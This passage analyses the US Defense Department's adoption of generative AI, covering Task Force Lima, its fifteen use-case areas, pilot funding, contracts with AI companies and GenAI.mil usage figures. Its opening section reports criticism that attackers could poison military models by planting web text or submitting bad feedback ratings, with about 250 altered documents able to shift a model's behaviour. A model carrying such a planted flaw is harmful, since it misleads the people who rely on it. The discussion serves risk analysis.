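A secure network controls where prompts go, but it does not make a model's answers correct. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) is the most detailed published criticism of using these models for military work. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation. The paper examines the use of commercial *foundation models*, general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT, in intelligence, surveillance and targeting, and concludes that militaries may have to separate their systems from such models altogether.

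They also argue that safety-critical engineering requires *traceability*, a record of every component and where it came from. Nobody can supply that record for a model trained on vast quantities of web text and on ratings from workers the military has never vetted. An attacker could make the model misbehave in particular situations by planting text on websites that developers later collect, or by submitting bad ratings. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf cited a finding by the AI company Anthropic that about 250 altered documents could change a model's behaviour.

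This objection applies to Lugo's cages. A cage can keep information from getting out, but a flaw planted during training would already be in the model. Khlaaf and colleagues also include the task force's second remedy, training on human feedback, in their list of routes of attack.

They also argue that the models are too inaccurate for this work, especially in situations unlike their training data. A model that a military built entirely for itself might solve the tracing problem, they say, but would not fix the inaccuracy. They cite simulations in which off-the-shelf models often made decisions that encouraged escalation, in hard-to-predict patterns. A third concern is that commercial models contain personal data an enemy could use to find or watch people. This matters more for targeting than for updating a plan.

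The argument about traceability has held up better than the one about accuracy. Khlaaf later said that generative AI output is often only 50% accurate. Her specific figures in the PBS interview, as low as 30% in some situations, come from an investigation two years earlier of Maven, the Pentagon's targeting system, and she did not present them as tests of LLMs in planning. Models have improved greatly since 2024 and now handle many problems that are new to them, but there is still no public test that establishes how accurate they are with a war plan.

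Even a good model can produce a poor result when several systems feed one another. The AI Now Institute made this point about targeting in 2026, when it released a report on AI "kill chains" with the monitoring group Airwars. Stackhouse's workflow similarly links four steps, as software extracts text, finds passages, estimates fuel and summarises the result. If each step were right 98% of the time, and errors were independent and uncorrected, the whole chain would be right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴).

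### How far human review answers the criticism

Officials had answered this objection before *Mind the Gap* appeared, saying that a person checks what the model produces and remains responsible for it. Lugo told the CSIS audience that staff could not blame Google or OpenAI for a bad report, because "You are the author", and that commanders would answer for decisions based on one. The head of US Central Command, which directs operations in the Middle East, took the same position during the war with Iran in March 2026. He said in a video message that PBS quoted that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

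Khlaaf points to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it against other evidence. She told PBS that the military hoped to use Maven to select 1,000 targets an hour, and that a team of 20 could replace an operation of 2,000. If those 20 people divided the targets between them and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per target, or 36 if two people had to agree on each one, which is too little time to trace the intelligence behind a strike.

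*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a paper on policing, argues more generally that it is incoherent to expect both the full productivity of general-purpose AI and meaningful human oversight, because proper review takes the time and expertise that the tool was supposed to free. This is too strong for some tasks. Checking a cited fuel rate can take much less time than finding it in a thousand pages, so a planner may save time and still check properly.

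The officials' reply is therefore fairly strong for the operation plan, because Stackhouse has expert colleagues and cited sources, and others will revise the draft before anyone acts on it. The reply is much weaker for rapid targeting, and planning is getting faster too. In July 2026 the Army tested an experimental planning tool called COA-GPT at a large exercise in California. The tool is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. If commanders come to expect plans at that speed, reviewers will be under pressure to check them just as quickly.

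Accountability gives people a reason to be careful and settles who answers for a mistake, but finding the mistake still requires checking. Accountability also requires a record of what the model contributed. Khlaaf told PBS that Central Command had admitted, in connection with a 2024 strike in Iraq, that it did not know whether some strikes had followed AI recommendations. She said this would be easy to log.

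*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines an imagined programme to buy an AI targeting system under the Pentagon's rules for acquiring software. The programme's manager would have to follow the department's responsible-AI policy, but the rules require no oversight plan and no specific review to confirm that meaningful human control is technically possible before development starts. Whether anyone confirms this depends on how each programme adapts the rules.

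## From hundreds of proposals to fifteen areas and funded pilots

The Pentagon closed Task Force Lima on 11 December 2024. By then the team had sorted its use cases into fifteen areas, and Plumb announced a new unit, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, to run pilots in them. DefenseScoop gave the areas from a department fact sheet:

- **Warfighting (eight areas):** operational planning; command and control, with support for decisions; logistics; intelligence; cyber operations; information operations; the development and testing of weapons; uncrewed and autonomous systems.
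- **Enterprise management (seven areas):** human resources; financial systems; procurement; supply chains and enterprise logistics; legal analysis and compliance; software development and cybersecurity; health care information management.

The department named five areas at the launch in 2023. Warfighting became one of the two headings, and business affairs roughly matches the other. Health now appears as health care information management. Readiness and policy are no longer listed by name, although other areas may cover parts of them. For instance, a tool that helps maintainers keep aircraft flying would improve readiness but could count as logistics.

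The list also includes weapons development and autonomous systems, which are closer to combat than Martell had wanted when he ruled out "anything kinetic". But it is hard to judge a tool's risk from the name of its area. Software that summarises missile test reports belongs under weapons development, yet it is much less dangerous than software that steers a missile.

The fifteen areas group the proposals without ranking them. The CDAO's public summary and the cell's web page contain no scores, order of priority or count of proposals per area. The unpublished report may contain a ranking, since Plumb said at a July 2024 event that the recommendations would help "prioritize the use cases" for experiments (CSIS, *AI Transformation at the DOD*, 2024).

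The earlier figures also cannot be matched to the new list, because Lugo had sorted the cases by the capability people wanted, while the fifteen areas are fields of work. Lugo found that most wanted only a chatbot, which could belong to any of the areas. Some proposals would fit several areas at once. Stackhouse's, for example, would fit operational planning, logistics and intelligence.

### The final report

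Plumb said at the July event that the task force was sending her its recommendations and that she would take them to the deputy secretary. A day later, DiNardo (2024) reported in *Task Force Lima report on generative AI nears 'final stages'* that the task force's report was due in August.

August passed without an announcement. DefenseScoop's *Questions on DOD's plans for generative AI swirl*, published in late October, reported that Pentagon spokespeople had granted no interviews with the task force since August and had not directly answered questions about the report. One said the CDAO was reviewing the recommendations in light of President Biden's new national security memorandum on AI, and promised details before the end of the year.

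In December Plumb said the team had needed only 12 of its 18 months. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon launches new generative AI ‘cell’ with $100M for pilots, experiments* (2024) inferred that the task force submitted its recommendations in August and that the department spent the next four months setting up the cell. This is plausible, but the CDAO's summary describes the report as in keeping with the October memorandum, so the CDAO was still writing after August. Breaking Defense also pointed out that the full 18 months would have ended after Biden's appointees had left office.

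The public received only a three-page executive summary. In it, CDAO officials described "widespread opportunities" for generative AI in operations and administration, and said units would have to experiment to find them. They listed four technical problems that limited its use: hallucination, poor explainability (nobody can say exactly why a model gave a particular answer), security flaws, and weak testing methods. They said leaders should use the technology only where it suited the task.

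Computing power was also scarce, even for the most advanced pilots. Many pilots relied on leaders with deep technical knowledge who could work directly with developers, which made them hard to expand because most units have no such leader. The department's purchasing process was suited to hardware, and its security approvals were too slow for software that changes every few months.

The CDAO's main advice was to keep running pilots. It wanted test teams inside the pilots, licences for the most advanced commercial models, and provisional security approval for LLM services at the main cloud companies. It recommended that the department buy commercial products where it could and save its own research for military tasks that those products could not handle. It also called for guidance on low-risk experiments and rewards for leaders who started responsible pilots.

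These recommendations are reasonable, but the summary contains no error rates, costs or measurements of time saved. It also does not make clear which recommendations came from the proposals. The department could have learned about hallucination and the shortage of computing power from a few pilots, without asking the whole force for ideas.

### What the $100 million was for

The cell's money came from the fiscal 2024 and 2025 research and development budgets. The CDAO would run the cell with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military. Breaking Defense reported that Plumb divided the money as follows.

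| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Awards to small and non-traditional companies for generative AI products | $40 million |
| Four pilots with the most advanced models, two in warfighting and two in enterprise management | $35 million |
| Computing power and test environments | $20 million |
| Experiments with users, through the GIDE series | $5 million |

About 400 companies had applied for the small-business money, and Plumb expected to make the awards in mid-January. Each pilot project would have received $8.75 million if the pilot money had been divided equally. The pilots were to run in 90-day increments, the same interval as GIDE.

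Half of the pilots were therefore in warfighting, although Lugo's first rule had been to start with low-risk work and Streilein had thought the back office most promising. The even split suggests that the CDAO was ready to experiment more widely than in 2023. The office may still have been cautious, because a pilot can test a planning tool on old data without anyone acting on the output. It is not known whether the two halves received equal funding.

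Plumb argued that testing would speed up adoption, an approach she called "better brakes make faster trains." A train that can stop in time can safely run faster, and a department that can detect a model's failures can try the model sooner. She said the required reliability would vary by case, since the risks of health data differ from those of autonomous systems. In July she had said that she wanted people to take some risks and that some experiments should fail.

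The argument is sound if the tests work. In December 2024 the CDAO still considered its testing techniques limited, and its trial of SelfCheckGPT had shown that a plausible measure of accuracy could be useless. Putting testers inside the pilots was a sensible response, since they could develop better methods on real tasks. But it meant the department was starting pilots while still developing the tests needed to catch their failures.

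### The delayed test environments

Many units could not try a model on their own work. In February 2024, Lugo had told the symposium covered by GovCIO Media that the task force would address this by opening a *sandbox*, a closed environment for experiments, within 30 days. Staff would learn to use the tools there while the team collected measurements and tried its testing methods. He said people asked him about it "at least twice a day".

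Ten months later, Plumb planned four sandboxes, one with each of the department's main cloud providers: Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Two would open in mid-January 2025 and two by the summer. This may have been a larger project than the one Lugo had in mind, so the dates don't necessarily show how long a single project was delayed. But easy access to a test environment was still only a plan when the task force closed. There seems to be no public announcement that any of the four opened.

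### What became of the pilots

Plumb had said the four pilots would start "immediately". About half a year later, SIGNAL Media's *Novel DoD Group Begins Prototype Production* reported that the cell's acting director, Jonathan Elliott, expected crews to begin building prototypes that month. The cell may have spent the time in between choosing companies and preparing contracts. Elliott wanted the prototypes within the year, with tests throughout development instead of one large test at the end.

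He could not discuss the use cases in detail because of classification rules, but he gave examples of the fields that interested the cell. The enterprise fields included financial analysis, audit and human resources, where companies already used the technology. The warfighting fields included complex logistics and the analysis of more data than people could read.

Elliott hoped that each prototype would also show whether generative AI suited a whole field of work. If one solved a logistics problem, he said, the department would know that logistics was "a right field for generative AI". But one success would not be enough to show that, because logistics covers everything from routing fuel to ordering spare parts, and a model that does one well may do the other badly. It is safer to judge each kind of task separately, as the acceptability criteria that the task force was supposed to write would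 have done.

At a conference on 4 June 2025, covered by MeriTalk, Elliott said that giving staff a chatbot to research and summarise information brought "massive productivity gains", but he gave no measurements. Judging by Johnson's earlier figures, the gain is smaller for users who check their summaries.

In a related test, the department had people probe LLMs used in health care for weaknesses and biases, and they found more than 800 potential issues, according to Biometric Update's *Pentagon invests 1 billion in commercial AI for national security missions*. The article does not identify this test as one of the cell's four pilots. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers the testers examined or how many of the issues were serious.

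No public source reports results from the four pilots. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, wrote in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* that the department is one of many large organisations with impressive pilots that "refuse to scale". The task force had noticed the same problem by December 2024, when units were struggling to expand their projects.

### Contracts with the leading AI companies

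In June 2025 the CDAO signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI, worth up to $200 million, for work in "both warfighting and enterprise domains". A month later, it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each also worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). These awards were to develop workflows for AI *agents*, which carry out a task in several steps with little supervision.

The ceilings, which are the most the department may spend, totaled $800 million, eight times the cell's initial budget. GovConWire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work* reported that the CDAO initially committed $1.9 million to OpenAI, less than 1% of the company's ceiling.

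The wording of the OpenAI agreement resembles the two headings of the task force's list, and DefenseScoop's report on the award mentioned the cell's areas. This is weak evidence that the list influenced the agreement, because the fifteen areas cover so much of the department's work that almost any AI contract would fall within one of them, and the CDAO's July announcement mentions neither the areas nor Task Force Lima. The task force's link to the cell is much better documented, because Plumb said the department had created the cell to carry out the task force's recommendations.

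Another purchase falls between these cases. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in June 2025 the CDAO paid $10 million to extend the Army's LLM workspace, run by the contractor Ask Sage, to combatant commands and Pentagon offices. The task force had recommended more secure tools for staff, but the tools it named were NIPRGPT and CamoGPT, and the Army workspace grew out of a separate Army study of generative AI. The CDAO may have followed the task force's general advice, but it chose a different product.

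### GenAI.mil

The largest development was GenAI.mil, which the department launched almost exactly a year after the task force closed. Google Cloud (2025) said the platform would offer Google's Gemini models to 3 million military and civilian personnel for unclassified work. Within two months of the launch, five of the six military branches had made it their preferred platform, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*.

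The platform meets much of the demand for chatbots that Lugo found in 2024. But the department could have predicted that office staff would want a chatbot without an inventory of use cases, and the platform's launch followed the push approach that Lugo had rejected. Headquarters chose the tool, and posters at the Pentagon said employees were "highly encouraged" to use it.

The connection with the company contracts is clearer. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI presented its place on the platform as building on its pilot with the CDAO. OpenAI made the announcement in February, and ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available at the end of August.

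Use of GenAI.mil grew quickly. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* gave the first large figure. Cameron Stanley, who now heads the CDAO, updated it for Congress in May in *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026). Later totals come from an official CDAO announcement (2026), a Fortune news report (2026), and a senior official's statement in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

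| Date in 2026 | Reported users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February | More than 1 million since launch | Department of War |
| May | More than 1.2 million | Stanley |
| 23 June | More than 1.6 million had used it | CDAO |
| 1 September | 1.7 million | Fortune |
| 24 September | More than 2 million in one week | Graham |

The last figure is the most impressive because it counts only people active in a single week, not everyone who has ever logged in. It equals about two-thirds of the workforce and exceeds the total reported three weeks earlier, so either at least 300,000 people joined in September or the two figures count users differently.

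Comparisons with earlier years also need care. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had just 80,000 AI users in December 2025 (DefenseScoop, 2026). But NIPRGPT alone had attracted 700,000 people by the time it closed, so Michael must have been using a narrower measure, perhaps the number of people active at the time.

These figures don't measure whether the answers were accurate or the work improved. The CDAO wrote in June that users had cut many tasks "from months to days", but gave no data. The task force had advised the department to teach users the limits of the models, but training had lagged behind access. Stanley told Congress that the department had trained more than 30,000 people on the platform, about one for every forty users.

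Some of the uses resemble the original proposals. In June 2026 the CDAO moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto GenAI.mil. The tool is close to the policy assistant Lugo described in 2023, and staff can now use it on the same platform as their other office work.

### Whether the fifteen areas still guide spending

The areas are still officially in use. CDAO's web page *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* still presents them as the priorities for the cell's pilots, and it has been edited since the department changed its name. However, the page doesn't name any pilots, and someone may have updated the department's name without reconsidering the rest of the text.

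The department's current plans have a different structure. In 2025 it moved the CDAO from the deputy secretary's supervision to the office in charge of research and engineering. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reported that some analysts feared this would bury AI work, while a senior CDAO official said it allowed the office to move faster. An AI strategy followed in January 2026, built around seven "Pace-Setting Projects", which CDAO lists on its home page:

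- **Warfighting:** Swarm Forge, for new ways of fighting with AI; Agent Network, for battle management and decision support; and Ender's Foundry, for simulation.
- **Intelligence:** Open Arsenal, for turning intelligence into weapons faster, and Project Grant, for deterrence.
- **Enterprise:** GenAI.mil, and Enterprise Agents for office workflows.

These projects overlap with the task force's areas. Agent Network includes campaign planning, for example, and Enterprise Agents could serve finance or procurement. But they are specific projects to build, while the fifteen areas were fields in which to look for projects. Health care and legal analysis have no project of their own.

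In his May 2026 testimony, Stanley traced the strategy to lessons from Project Maven, the military's older effort to analyse drone video with AI. He did not mention Task Force Lima, the cell or the fifteen areas. This omission makes it unlikely that the list guided the largest decisions, though staff may still have been using it, since testimony to Congress tends to focus on current programmes.

The fiscal 2026 budget request also suggests that the fifteen areas no longer decide which pilots receive money. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities*, a summary of the request, describes a "Frontier AI" effort in which the department would work with companies and combatant commands on gaps in their missions and develop criteria for taking on new pilots. This approach is much like the cell's. If the fifteen areas still decided funding, they would naturally appear in those criteria, but the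 summary does not mention the areas.
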